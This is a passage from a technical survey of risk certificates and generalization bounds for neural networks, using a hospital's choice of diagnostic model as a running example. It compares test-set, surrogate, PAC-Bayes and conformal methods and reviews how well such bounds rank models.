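A valid bound for an unmodified network can go through a second model. Let f be the network that the hospital wants to use and h a surrogate, meaning another model that is easier to certify. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two give different answers. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P( f(x) ≠ h(x) )

Any valid method can be used to bound R(h). Bounding the second term takes only unlabelled cases that neither model has used in training, because the analyst only compares the two models' answers. If they differ on 200 of 10,000 new scans, the true rate of disagreement is at most about 2.4% with 99% probability. For this step, the hospital doesn't need biopsies, changes to f or access to its weights.

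Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of surrogate, including one from Pick-To-Learn, a method that builds a model from a small selection of the training cases and uses the remaining cases to check it. The bound has to account for the choice of cases, which loosens it considerably. For 1,000 cases out of 36,000, the number of possible selections alone adds about 26 percentage points.

Another surrogate was a network trained on a random subset of the images. Because the choice of subset doesn't depend on the labels, there is nothing to pay for, and the remaining images serve as an ordinary test set. The resulting limits on the error rate of f, each with 99% probability, were:

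| How the surrogate was certified | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset, tested on the rest | 1.78% | 17.36% |
| Compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.88% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| *Measured error of f* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The tightest bound on each task thus relies on held-out labels for the surrogate. A hospital with such labels could test f on them directly, provided f was not trained on them.

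The sum is loose whenever the surrogate is less accurate than f. Their disagreement rate is at least the difference between their error rates, so the bound exceeds the true risk of f by at least twice that difference. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate had a measured error of 15.0% and f had 5.8%, so the bound could not have been much below 24% even if both terms had been known exactly. A surrogate as accurate as f would avoid this gap, but it is usually as hard to certify as f.

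Göring and colleagues get a better surrogate from the network's own internal representation. They divide the training images into five parts and retrain the network five times, leaving out a different part each time. For each left-out image, they find the most similar training images according to the retrained network's last hidden layer and take a majority vote of their labels. This nearest-neighbour classifier is the surrogate. They then add three rates:

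1. how often the surrogate is wrong on the left-out images;
2. how often the surrogate and the retrained network disagree on those images;
3. how often the retrained network and the original one disagree on new, unlabelled images.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Adding margins for chance to their total gives a bound of 12.4% that holds with 95% probability, compared with a test error of 4.3%. For a ResNet-18, the bound was 13.0% and the test error 4.7%. The original network stays unchanged, but the retraining takes roughly four times as much computation as the original training, which would be a heavy burden at ImageNet scale.

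This method gives a high error bound for a network that memorizes random labels. The surrogate is built without the labels of the left-out images, so it would be wrong on about 90% of them, and the total would be at least about 90%.

Non-vacuous bounds therefore exist for unmodified deep networks, but on CIFAR-10 the best bounds for networks trained from scratch are still about three times the measured error. CIFAR-100 is harder, with 100 classes and only 500 training images per class. On it, the ResNet-50 had a bound of 44.6% and a test error of 19.4%, while a small Vision Transformer had a bound of 99.3% and a test error of 37.1%. The Vision Transformer's three rates were 43.7%, 20.2% and 35.4%, so its predictions changed a great deal when a fifth of the training images were missing.

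The disagreement method can also be applied to language models, with mixed results. Bazinet and colleagues tested it on DistilBERT and GPT-2, both fairly small by current standards, for classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used a loss that can't exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a measured loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a measured loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152, which is too close to the maximum to rule out much. The compressed surrogate for GPT-2 had a measured loss of 0.035, much worse than GPT-2's own, and this widened the gap between GPT-2's measured loss and its bound.

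Comparing two models is more informative when they are nearly the same. Developers often round a network's weights to fewer bits so that it runs faster and needs less memory. Bazinet and colleagues bounded the resulting change in error rate at about 2 percentage points for 4-bit versions of both language models. If the hospital had already tested its network and wanted to run a rounded version on cheaper hardware, it could bound the increase in error rate in the same way, using only new unlabelled scans.

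## Testing on held-out data

A hospital can put an upper bound on a network's error rate by counting the network's mistakes on labelled scans that were not used in training. For 800 errors in 10,000 scans, Hoeffding's inequality gave an upper bound of 9.2%. The formula is simple but less accurate than an exact calculation, which gives a smaller upper bound from the same scans.

Suppose the network's true error rate is p. If the m test cases are independent draws from the population, the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The chance of k errors or fewer is

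Bin(m, k, p) = Σ (m choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(m−j), summed over j from 0 to k

The chance that a network with true error rate p makes no more errors than were observed on the test set falls as p rises. The test-set bound is the largest p for which this chance is still at least δ. Langford traces the calculation to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. The bound is below the true error rate only if the network makes so few errors that, at its true error rate, the chance of doing that well or better is less than δ. This happens with probability less than δ.

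For the hospital's 800 errors and δ = 0.05, the exact bound is 8.5%, so the margin is less than half of Hoeffding's. The gain is larger when errors are rare. After 10,000 scans without a mistake, Hoeffding's formula still adds 1.2 points, while the exact bound is 0.03%, or roughly 3/m. A common textbook method adds two standard deviations to the observed error rate. With no errors the standard deviation is zero, so after only ten correct answers in a row this method would give an upper bound of zero. Langford recommends the exact bound partly for this reason and calls it "essentially, perfectly tight". If the true error rate is high enough, the exact bound fails on almost exactly a fraction δ of test sets, so a cleverer formula could hardly improve on it.

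The test-set bound is therefore a certificate like the others, and it too can fail with probability up to δ. A test with a confidence limit is also a theoretical guarantee, so a vendor is wrong to present theoretical guarantees as firmer than tests. The important difference is whether the data was already used for training, because only then does the bound have to allow for the search over networks.

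A held-out test gives an upper limit on the total risk, but deriving an upper limit on the excess risk from it requires some knowledge of the irreducible risk. Held-out cases can, however, refute an excess-risk certificate. Suppose the vendor certifies an excess error rate of at most 1 percentage point, and the hospital runs a rival network on the same 10,000 scans. Only the rival is right on 300 scans, and only the vendor's network is right on 100. Exact confidence limits on the rates of these two outcomes show, with 95% confidence, that the vendor's network has an error rate at least 1.4 percentage points higher than the rival's. The best possible predictor is at least as good as the rival, so the excess risk is also at least 1.4 points and the certificate is wrong.

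### Two comparisons with training-data bounds

Than and Phan use training data to bound the error rate of a large Vision Transformer at 30.0%. The model misclassifies 10,169 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or 20.3%, which gives an exact 95% upper bound of 20.6% on its error rate. The validation bound is 0.3 points above the measured error, compared with 9.6 points for the training-data bound.

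Even the 30.0% bound depends on the validation images, which Than and Phan clustered to define their regions. Without these images, their lowest bound for this network is 35.4%. Their proof also has a gap, so the comparison makes the training-data bound look better than it should.

In the second comparison, the disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues used 9,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to give a valid 99% upper limit of 17.4% on the error rate of a ResNet-18, whose measured error was 5.8%. If someone labelled these images and the network erred on 5.8% of them, the exact 99% limit would be 6.4%.

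Testing on 70 labeled images would be enough to give a tighter limit than the disagreement bound. The network would make about four errors on them, which gives a 99% upper confidence limit of about 16% on its error rate.

### Reusing a test set

The 20.6% figure holds only if the 50,000 images did not influence the choice of model. Langford describes the test as a game between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must commit to a model before seeing the test cases. A hospital can enforce this by collecting its test scans after the vendor has handed over the finished network. This condition is harder to check for language models, because their first round of training uses large parts of the web and may have included the test cases.

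Limited reuse of the test data raises the error limit only slightly if the analyst accounts for it. When the hospital picks the best of K finished networks by their test errors, it can divide δ by K, as in the classical fix for training data. The most accurate of the 30 networks in Than and Phan's study has an error rate of 11.8% on the validation images. Its 95% limit is 12.2% after correcting for the choice among all 30, compared with 12.0% if the analyst had chosen it in advance.

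This correction assumes a list of networks fixed before anyone sees a test result, but developers usually change a network in response to its test score and then test again. To be safe, an analyst has to count every network the developers could have built, given all the scores they might have seen. If the developers learn only whether each new version beat the previous best, 100 rounds can lead to 2^100 networks, and the Hoeffding margin for 50,000 images is 2.7 points. If they see the exact number of errors each time, there are 50,001 possible results per round and the margin is about 10 points.

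Those are worst cases, and reusing a test set seems to do less damage in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. However, gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones, which is hard to explain if the gains came from tuning to the old test set. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. Ishida and colleagues did find signs of some overfitting to the original CIFAR-10 test set. For a certificate, it is sensible to use fresh cases, and to use them only once. A public benchmark that thousands of developers have used can support an estimate, but the δ for that estimate is unknown.

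### Doing without a test set

The strongest argument for computing certificates from training data is that cases kept for testing can't be used for training. Langford points out that for some natural learning problems, adding the test cases to the training set would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. Losing those cases matters most when labels are scarce, for instance when each one requires a biopsy of a patient with a rare disease.

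In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) examined how tight the bounds can be with only 30 to 60 cases. They used a simple, artificial task, sorting points on a line into two classes. For each kind of bound, they optimized a separate learning method on 80,000 generated data sets to make that bound as tight as possible. They then compared the average bounds on 1,024 new data sets, with δ = 0.1.

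Foong and colleagues found that the exact test-set bound was the tightest overall, with 40% of the cases used for training and 60% for testing. PAC-Bayes bounds, which allow training on every case, came close. They slightly beat the Chernoff version of the test-set bound, which is tighter than Hoeffding's and looser than the exact one. These differences matter in small samples. With one error in 18 test cases and δ = 0.1, the upper limit on the error rate is 20% from the exact formula, 24% from Chernoff's and 31% from Hoeffding's. Foong and colleagues also proved that when training leaves the prior unchanged, the usual PAC-Bayes argument can at best match the Chernoff version, which puts it at a disadvantage to the exact bound.

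But at the 40% split, the model with the tightest guarantee had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes model, which had learned from all the cases. With 30 patients, a hospital that chose its model by the guarantee would therefore make about twice as many mistakes.

The argument weakens quickly as data sets grow. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) study language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They adapted five existing judges to four labelled data sets by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One add-on compressed to 80 bits, which was short enough to give a useful bound from the training data. On Egida, which has 792 training examples, the certificate for a judge with about a billion weights was 39.4% and its measured error was 20.4%. On BeaverTails,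 which has 300,567, the certificate was 22.6% and the measured error was 21.3%.

Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1% and 50% of the examples and computed test-set bounds to compare with the training-data certificates. When they held out very little, the certificates were tighter, by up to 27 points on Egida. On the two smallest data sets, the test-set bounds became tighter than the certificates when about 10% of the examples were held out, which is about 80 examples on one and 130 on the other. On a set of 28,984 examples, this happened at about 1%, or 290 examples. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other throughout.

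These comparisons used the Chernoff version of the test-set bound. For 16 errors in 79 examples, the Chernoff bound gives a 95% upper limit of 33%, while the exact bound gives 29%. For error rates, the exact bound would therefore have been tighter than the training-data certificates with even fewer test examples.

Holding out examples didn't make the judges worse on average. Lamb and colleagues chose among nine versions of the add-on for the smallest Llama Guard judge in two ways. They either trained on all the examples and took the version with the lowest certificate, or trained on 90% and took the version with the fewest errors on the remaining 10%. The average test error was 21.7% with the first method and 20.9% with the second. On Egida, the errors were 20.4% and 16.8%, because the version with the lowest certificate was very short and a longer one worked better.

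Getting a useful certificate from training data can therefore mean using a less accurate model. On BeaverTails, the compressed add-ons had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the standard ones, but the training-data bound for the standard add-ons was 100%, which guarantees nothing. A developer who relies on a test set can keep the standard add-on.

Langford compared bounds for decision trees and found that, on some of the smaller data sets, a bound computed from the full training set was better than one computed from a held-out fifth of the data. But for neural networks in general, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) still describes the best training-data bounds as much weaker than estimates from a conventional split.

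Sometimes no sensible split exists. In Wainwright's denoising tests, the data were a single noisy photograph. If an analyst hid some pixels, the method would have to predict them from their neighbours, which is a different task from removing noise. The hidden pixels are also noisy, so the error on them would include the noise variance. Wild refitting has an advantage here because it uses the whole picture and targets the excess risk directly, although its guarantee still contains the unknown terms.

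A single time series, such as one patient's heart rate, is also hard to split. Neighbouring measurements resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies of the test points into the training set. Testing on the end of the series avoids this, but that part may be unusual, and its measurements are still not independent. Bounds computed from training data don't solve the problem, because those for total risk generally assume independent cases and wild refitting assumes independent noise.

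### Testing a training procedure

A test-set bound covers one finished network. If the vendor retrains the network every month, the hospital might prefer a guarantee for the training procedure, so that it doesn't have to test every new version. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that such a guarantee is much harder to get.

They consider an analyst who has N labelled cases and wants to show that a procedure trained on n cases has an average risk below some threshold τ. The average is over all the training sets the procedure might receive. The analyst may run the procedure any finite number of times, on real or simulated data, but can't look inside it. The test has to be valid for every procedure and every population, with a probability of at most α of passing one whose average risk is τ or more. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and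 the worst possible rule is always wrong, a procedure with average risk R passes with probability at most about

α (1 + (τ − R)/(1 − τ))^(N/n)

Suppose the vendor trains on 10,000 scans, the hospital wants an average error rate below 20%, and α is 5%. With 50,000 labelled scans, even a procedure that always produces a perfect network has at most a 15% chance of passing. Guaranteeing that it passes would take about 134,000 scans.

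An analyst can learn a lot about one network from 40,000 test scans, but little about the networks that other training sets would have produced. To learn about those, the analyst needs more training sets. Luo and Barber show that a very simple test is close to the best possible. It divides the data into separate batches, trains a network on each and tries it on a single new case. Cross-validation, resampling and simulated data can't do much better without further assumptions. If the loss has no upper limit, a good training procedure passes with probability no higher than α, which makes testing useless.

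The limit remains even if we assume that the procedure is stable, meaning that adding or removing one training case changes the average loss very little. Stability helps only when it is so strong that nearly every training set leads to a network with the same risk, and then testing one network is enough anyway. Luo and Barber prove similar limits for showing that one procedure is better than another, as papers on new training methods usually claim.

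For the hospital, this means testing every new version. If the vendor has changed the network only slightly, it may be enough to use unlabelled scans to bound how often the old and new versions disagree.

### Setting a threshold to meet a target

The hospital can also choose an error rate it can accept and then, without changing the network itself, adjust how it uses the network until the test-set bound meets that target.

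*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) aims to meet a target error rate by letting the network abstain. For each scan, the network gives an answer and a confidence score, and the hospital accepts the answer only if the score is above a cutoff. A binary search over the held-out scans looks for the lowest cutoff at which the bound on the error rate among accepted answers is still within the target. Because the search computes several bounds on the same scans, it must divide δ, the allowed probability of failure, among them. With 10,000 scans, the search takes 14 steps, so each bound gets δ/14.

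Suppose the target is 2% and δ is 0.05. At one cutoff, the network answers 7,000 of 10,000 scans and gets 125 wrong. The observed error rate is 1.8%, but the bound is 2.3%, so the search raises the cutoff. At a higher cutoff, the network answers 6,000 scans and gets 80 wrong, and the bound is 1.8%. The hospital could use this cutoff and send the other 40% of scans to a radiologist. The guarantee doesn't limit that share, so a poor network can meet the target by answering very few scans. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the images. Their test counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

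Learn then Test, a later method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, extends the idea to other losses and other adjustable settings. *Semantic segmentation of light-toned veins in multimodal ChemCam data* applies it to images from an instrument on Mars and states the guarantee as

P( R(λ̂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where λ̂ is the chosen setting and ε is the target. The analyst starts with a list of settings and assumes that each one has a risk above ε. A setting becomes available only if the held-out data reject this assumption, with a correction for the number of settings tested. The loss can reflect what matters in the application. A hospital looking for tumours could count the share of tumour tissue missed, since a false alarm usually leads only to another test.

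Risk-controlling prediction sets are a related method for systems that return several possible diagnoses. The analyst starts with the largest sets and shrinks them for as long as the bound on the miss rate (how often a set leaves out the true diagnosis) stays below the target. Shrinking the sets can only raise the true miss rate, so the search goes too far only if the bound is too low at the point where the true rate reaches the target. A single δ therefore applies to the whole search, however many settings the analyst tries.

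### An average guarantee or a high-probability one

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee. It limits the risk only on average over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn, whereas the methods above limit the risk of the threshold actually chosen, with probability 1 − δ.

Suppose the hospital wants to miss at most 5% of ill patients. It flags a patient if the network's estimate is at or above a threshold, and it has held-out scans from n patients known to be ill. If the threshold misses m of these patients, (m + 1)/(n + 1) must be at most 5% for the average guarantee. With 2,000 ill patients, the hospital sorts their estimates from lowest to highest and uses the 100th as the threshold. This misses 99 patients, and (99 + 1)/2,001 is just under 5%.

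The next ill patient's estimate is equally likely to fall into any of the 2,001 positions among the sorted estimates, and only 100 of these are below the threshold. This requires exchangeability, meaning that the new patient and the calibration patients were equally likely to arrive in any order.

But the true miss rate depends on which 2,000 patients the hospital happened to have. For nearly half of the possible samples it is above 5%, and for one in twenty it is above 5.8%. To keep it below 5% with 95% probability, the hospital needs the exact test-set bound. At most 83 of the 2,000 patients can then fall below the threshold, so it has to use the 84th-lowest estimate. The difference grows as the sample shrinks:

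| Ill patients in the sample | Threshold for a 5% miss rate on average | Threshold for a 5% miss rate with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | lowest estimate | none available |
| 59 | 3rd-lowest | lowest estimate |
| 100 | 5th-lowest | 2nd-lowest |
| 2,000 | 100th-lowest | 84th-lowest |

With 100 ill patients and the average guarantee, one sample in twenty leads to a miss rate above 8.9%. A hospital that sets its threshold once and keeps it for years depends on a single sample, so the high-probability guarantee suits it better. Neither guarantee limits the number of healthy patients flagged, which rises as the threshold falls.

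*Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* limits false alarms from fibre-optic sensors with the average rule, which gives the same minimum of 19 calibration cases for a 5% target. With fewer cases, the correct threshold is infinite and the system should raise no automatic alarms. The code released with the paper instead uses the largest calibration score. A user can't see this from the theorem alone, and the paper warns that it voids the guarantee.

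### Results in medicine

*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested these methods on pancreatic cancer. A classifier carried over from other groups of patients assigned tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data, to one of two molecular subtypes. Each of four calibration procedures produced a set of possible subtypes for each patient, which was meant to include the true subtype for 95% of patients.

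None of the four procedures came close to the target. Conformal risk control reached 85.3%, and a procedure based on cross-validation reached 78.0%. The other two calibrate each subtype separately, and both reached 84.7%, though one of them also corrects for differences between the patient groups. All four met a lower target of 80%.

Conformal risk control also named exactly one subtype for every patient. About 15% of patients therefore got a wrong answer with nothing to mark it as doubtful, although the procedure was set to allow only 5%. The study attributes the excess errors to the move between patient groups, which breaks exchangeability. In a sample of reasonable size, the difference between an average guarantee and a high-probability one would be far smaller than this 10-point gap.

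*PathoSafe* found a similar failure without a change of hospital or patient group, in microscope images where many cells come from the same slide. A certificate that treated each cell as an independent case held in only 20% of repeated splits that kept the test slides separate from the calibration slides. Cells on one slide share the same staining and the same patient, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand separate slides. Calibrating on whole slides accounts for this, but the public data contained so few slides that the certificate became looser by 0.266, on a scale where 1 is the maximum risk.

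## How loose bounds affect model choice and trust

A valid certificate, however loose, understates a model's excess risk with probability at most δ. Looseness therefore does no harm to someone who only wants protection from bad models. But it can make a good model look bad, or look worse than an inferior one.

### Refusals caused by looseness

Suppose the hospital accepts only networks with a certified error rate of at most 25%. A vendor's network is wrong on 12% of patients, but its certificate, computed from the training data, is 32%, so the hospital refuses it. A network that is wrong on 31% of patients could have the same certificate. The hospital would refuse both, without learning which is better. If its doctors are wrong on 18% of patients without the network, refusing the better network leads to 6 more mistakes per 100 patients than using it. Nobody will trace those mistakes to the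 refusal, because the hospital never used the network.

Some certification methods give bounds so loose that a hospital using them would reject every network. Than and Phan computed error bounds for 30 ImageNet networks, and the lowest was 30.0%. A hospital that required a bound of 25% or less would reject all 30, although 25 of them have measured error rates below 25%. Even a network with no training errors would fail, because the formula adds at least 26.5 percentage points to the training error.

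A small test can prevent such a refusal. If the 12% network makes at most 17 mistakes on 100 fresh labelled scans from the hospital, the exact 95% upper limit on its error rate is below 25%. A network with a true error rate of 12% will make 17 or fewer mistakes about 95% of the time.

A limit on certificates also gives vendors a reason to build models that are easy to certify. Such models may be less accurate, which was true of the compressed safety judges that Lamb and colleagues studied.

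### Choosing the model with the lowest bound

Looseness wouldn't affect the choice between models if it were the same for all of them. For two models A and B with bounds U, true risks R and looseness L,

U_A − U_B = (R_A − R_B) + (L_A − L_B)

The bounds are sure to put the models in the right order only if their looseness differs by less than their risks do.

The ImageNet networks often fail this condition. With regions drawn around random points in the space of images, a large Vision Transformer (ViT L 16 V1) has a bound of 40.1% and a test error of 20.3%, while the end-to-end version of RegNet Y 128GF has a bound of 42.2% and a test error of 11.8%. The Vision Transformer's bound is about 2 points lower, but RegNet's gap between bound and test error is almost 11 points larger. Someone who chose the model with the lower bound would get about 1.7 times as many errors.

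The formula adds the same 36.7 points to every network's training error, so the bounds rank the networks exactly as their training errors do. The Vision Transformer has the lowest training error of the 30 networks, but 18 others have a lower test error. The bound puts 117 of the 435 possible pairs of networks in the wrong order. It does worst among the ten networks with the lowest bounds, where it puts 27 of 45 pairs in the wrong order, more than random choice would on average.

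Than and Phan also give a more detailed bound, which depends on how often a network errs in each region. Its correlation with test error is 0.989, compared with 0.790 for the simple bound and for the training error alone. But the improvement comes from held-out labels. When they compute the detailed bound's added term from validation images, its correlation with test error is 0.992, compared with 0.793 when they use training images. Anyone with labelled validation images can rank the networks by their errors on those images without the bound.

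A valid bound can also rank models badly. The disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues bounds a network's error rate by adding a surrogate's error rate to the rate at which the two disagree. If the surrogate errs on 15% of cases, a network that errs on 6% must disagree with it on at least 9%, so its bound is at least 24%. A network that errs on 12% might disagree on only 3%, for a bound of 18%. When all the candidates share one surrogate, the method ranks them by how often they agree with it, so an exact copy of the surrogate would rank first.

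Upper bounds alone cannot prove that one model is better than another, since the true risk of each could be anywhere below its bound. To show that model A has lower risk than model B, an analyst needs an upper bound for A that is below a lower bound for B, or a direct comparison on the same cases.

### Bounds as predictors of error

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested whether the quantities in these bounds at least rise and fall with the true error. They trained more than 10,000 image networks and compared over 40 measures. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven training settings with three values each. They checked how well each measure ranked these networks by generalization gap. Nearly all the networks had training errors below 1%, so the gap was almost the same as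 the test error.

They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. For comparison, they also ranked the networks by the true gap after adding random noise to it:

| Ranking by | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | 23% |
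| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 65% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 74% |
| True gap with noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 72% |
| True gap with noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 86% |

A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch its input. The path norm combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. Sharpness measures how much small changes to the weights raise the training error.

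Choosing the network with the lower spectral bound would have been wrong 77% of the time. The number of weights, which the classical bounds use, was also negatively correlated with the gap, because deeper networks had more weights but smaller gaps. For a network that errs on 20% of images, a test on 64 labelled images has a random error of about 5 percentage points, and a test on 400 has about 2. Judging by the noisy rankings, the best sharpness measure therefore ranks networks about as well as a test on 64 images would, and much worse than a test on 400.

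A positive τ can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure based only on a network's depth would score 0.362, higher than the PAC-Bayes bound, even though it couldn't distinguish two networks of the same depth. When they changed one training setting at a time and averaged the results, the depth measure scored only 0.11 and the PAC-Bayes bound 0.36.

Results were similar for medical images. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) found that PAC-Bayes measures based on flatness, the opposite of sharpness, correlated best overall with performance on new cases, but many measures failed completely on at least one pair of network groups. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls such results a "double blow", since the bounds are too loose for practical use and don't rank models accurately.

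A theorem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) explains part of this failure. It applies to any estimate of the true error that depends only on the training set and the trained model. If the training set has at most half as many cases as the VC dimension of the model class, no such estimate can reliably come much closer than 12.5 percentage points to the true error for all training procedures and populations. The problem affects at least 49% of the combinations of procedure and population that the paper considers, so it isn't limited to a few contrived populations.

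A simple example shows where a figure like 12.5 comes from. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common scans, and a network fits the labels of all 500 that are in its training set. It might also be right about the other 500, which would make its error rate zero. Or their labels might be unrelated to its answers, so that it gets about half of them wrong and its error rate is about 25%. The training set and the network are identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only these gives the same number. An estimate of the error rate must therefore be off by at least 12.5 points in one of the cases, and an upper bound that holds in the second case must be at least 25 points too high in the first.

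Bounds that also account for the training procedure can do better, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a procedure learns well across certain rich families of problems, no bound for it can be tight on every population. A tight bound therefore requires assumptions about the population or the procedure. They acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds their first theorem covers. Neither of their theorems applies to held-out testing, which uses new data.

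Later experiments suggest that even the better measures are unreliable. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a ResNet-50 image network on Fashion-MNIST with Adam, a common training algorithm. Reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to, in some cases, 100,000 or more, but barely changed the test error. They also prove that, for some networks, a different training schedule can make the weights much larger without changing any prediction. A vendor could use this to change a measure based on the size of the weights without making the network better or worse.

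Other measures were steadier but didn't reflect important differences. One PAC-Bayes measure had almost the same value for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although their error rates were clearly different. A second PAC-Bayes bound is based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. It was fairly tight and correctly ranked two-class versions of the three data sets, so a hospital could use it to judge which task is harder. But the bound doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it gives the same value to a well-trained and a badly trained network with the same design and data, and couldn't help the hospital choose which to buy.

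Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022, which are among the tightest for deep networks. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound's complexity term hardly changed as the training set grew. Most of the bound was the training error of the compressed network, which was much larger than that of the original. Ranking networks by such a bound may therefore favour those that lose the least accuracy when compressed. That ranking would suit a developer who plans to use the compressed versions, but not a hospital that will run the originals.

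### When a loose bound ranks well

Wainwright had more success using wild refitting to choose models. In the image tests, the amount of smoothing he selected this way was either as good as the best choice or somewhat worse.

In each test, the candidates were versions of one method applied to the same picture and differed only in the amount of smoothing. The noise and the noise scale ρ were also the same, so the estimates were probably too high or too low by similar amounts. Looseness cancels out when the errors are similar in this way. The ImageNet networks, by contrast, differed in design, size and training.

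An estimate can also help in choosing between models without being a valid bound. One that was always half the true risk would be too low every time but would still rank every model correctly. In the earlier example with linear models and 1,000 cases, the limit from the simplified refitting procedure rises with the true excess risk up to 500 parameters, so it ranks those models correctly. Beyond 500 parameters, the limit falls while the excess risk keeps rising, so it ranks those models in reverse order.

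Wild estimates are most useful for adjusting one setting of a method that is far from memorizing its training labels. A developer could use them to choose the amount of smoothing and then test the chosen model on new cases. The estimates are a poor basis for choosing between two vendors' networks, which may have memorized their training labels to different degrees.

### How people respond to stated uncertainty

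The effect of a loose certificate also depends on how people read it. The closest experimental evidence concerns conformal prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that a model gives for each case. Calibration on held-out cases ensures that the list contains the right answer with a chosen probability, on average. Like certificates, these sets can have the same guarantee but very different widths.

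In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial whose main part had 450 participants. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown briefly, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time, but the conformal sets averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

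In all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three answers. The difference was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of individual accuracy, a medium-sized effect. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the smaller sets and partly to the variation in their size, which shows people when the model's prediction is uncertain.

A follow-up with 50 more people tested the effect of width more directly. On the emotion task, the researchers used a less efficient procedure that raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 without changing the target coverage. Accuracy was 56.9% with the larger sets and 59.1% with the smaller ones. This fits the idea that unnecessary width makes a guarantee less useful, but each figure has a margin of error of more than a point, so the difference could be due to chance.

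*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results for images. In the study, 600 people each labelled 16 ImageNet pictures. They saw either no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. The top answers came with the model's own confidence scores. Four of each person's pictures were ordinary, and twelve had artificial distortions such as blur, snow or frost.

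On undistorted images, people who saw conformal sets did no better than those who saw the top answers, and sometimes did worse. On distorted images, the sets helped somewhat, especially when they were small. About one in twenty of the 25,000 undistorted images from which the researchers drew their examples had a set of more than 60 answers. A set that large may keep its guarantee, but it is of little use to a person, much like a nearly vacuous bound.

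The two experiments' results may differ on ordinary pictures because they used different comparisons. The lists in the first trial always contained three answers and had no confidence scores, so they didn't show the model's confidence. The top answers in the second trial already had scores, which were fairly reliable on ordinary pictures.

Both experiments also measured reliance. In the first trial, the researchers told participants that the sets contained the right answer 94%, 92% or 98% of the time, depending on the task. People with conformal sets chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, close to the rates they had been told. But on the emotion task they were right only 59% of the time with the model's help, while the model's top answer was right 67% of the time. In the second trial, Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to rely too much on predictions even when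 the confidence scores were wrong. Participants said they would pay similar amounts for each kind of help.

The two experiments provide only indirect evidence about risk certificates, because no participant saw a bound on a model's overall error rate or a model labelled "certified". A prediction set helps with one case, whereas a certificate is a single number for the whole model. The participants were members of the public doing low-stakes tasks, and those in the first trial saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. A hospital manager may see a certificate once and wait years for evidence of whether the decision was right. The experiments make it plausible that a bound's width matters and that people can trust a model too much, but their effect sizes don't carry over to certificates.

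The percentage attached to a risk certificate means something different from the percentage attached to a prediction set. People who are told that a prediction set contains the right answer 94% of the time have good reason to choose from it about that often. The 95% attached to a risk certificate is the reliability of the procedure that produced the limit on the error rate. A doctor who remembers only "95%" might follow the network's advice as if it were right 95% of the time, even if the certified limit on its error rate is 32%.

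*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. A set's guarantee doesn't determine how likely each of its answers is, and a doctor needs those probabilities to weigh the consequences of different treatments. Similarly, an upper limit on risk doesn't determine how many errors a hospital should expect.

### Mistaking a limit for an estimate

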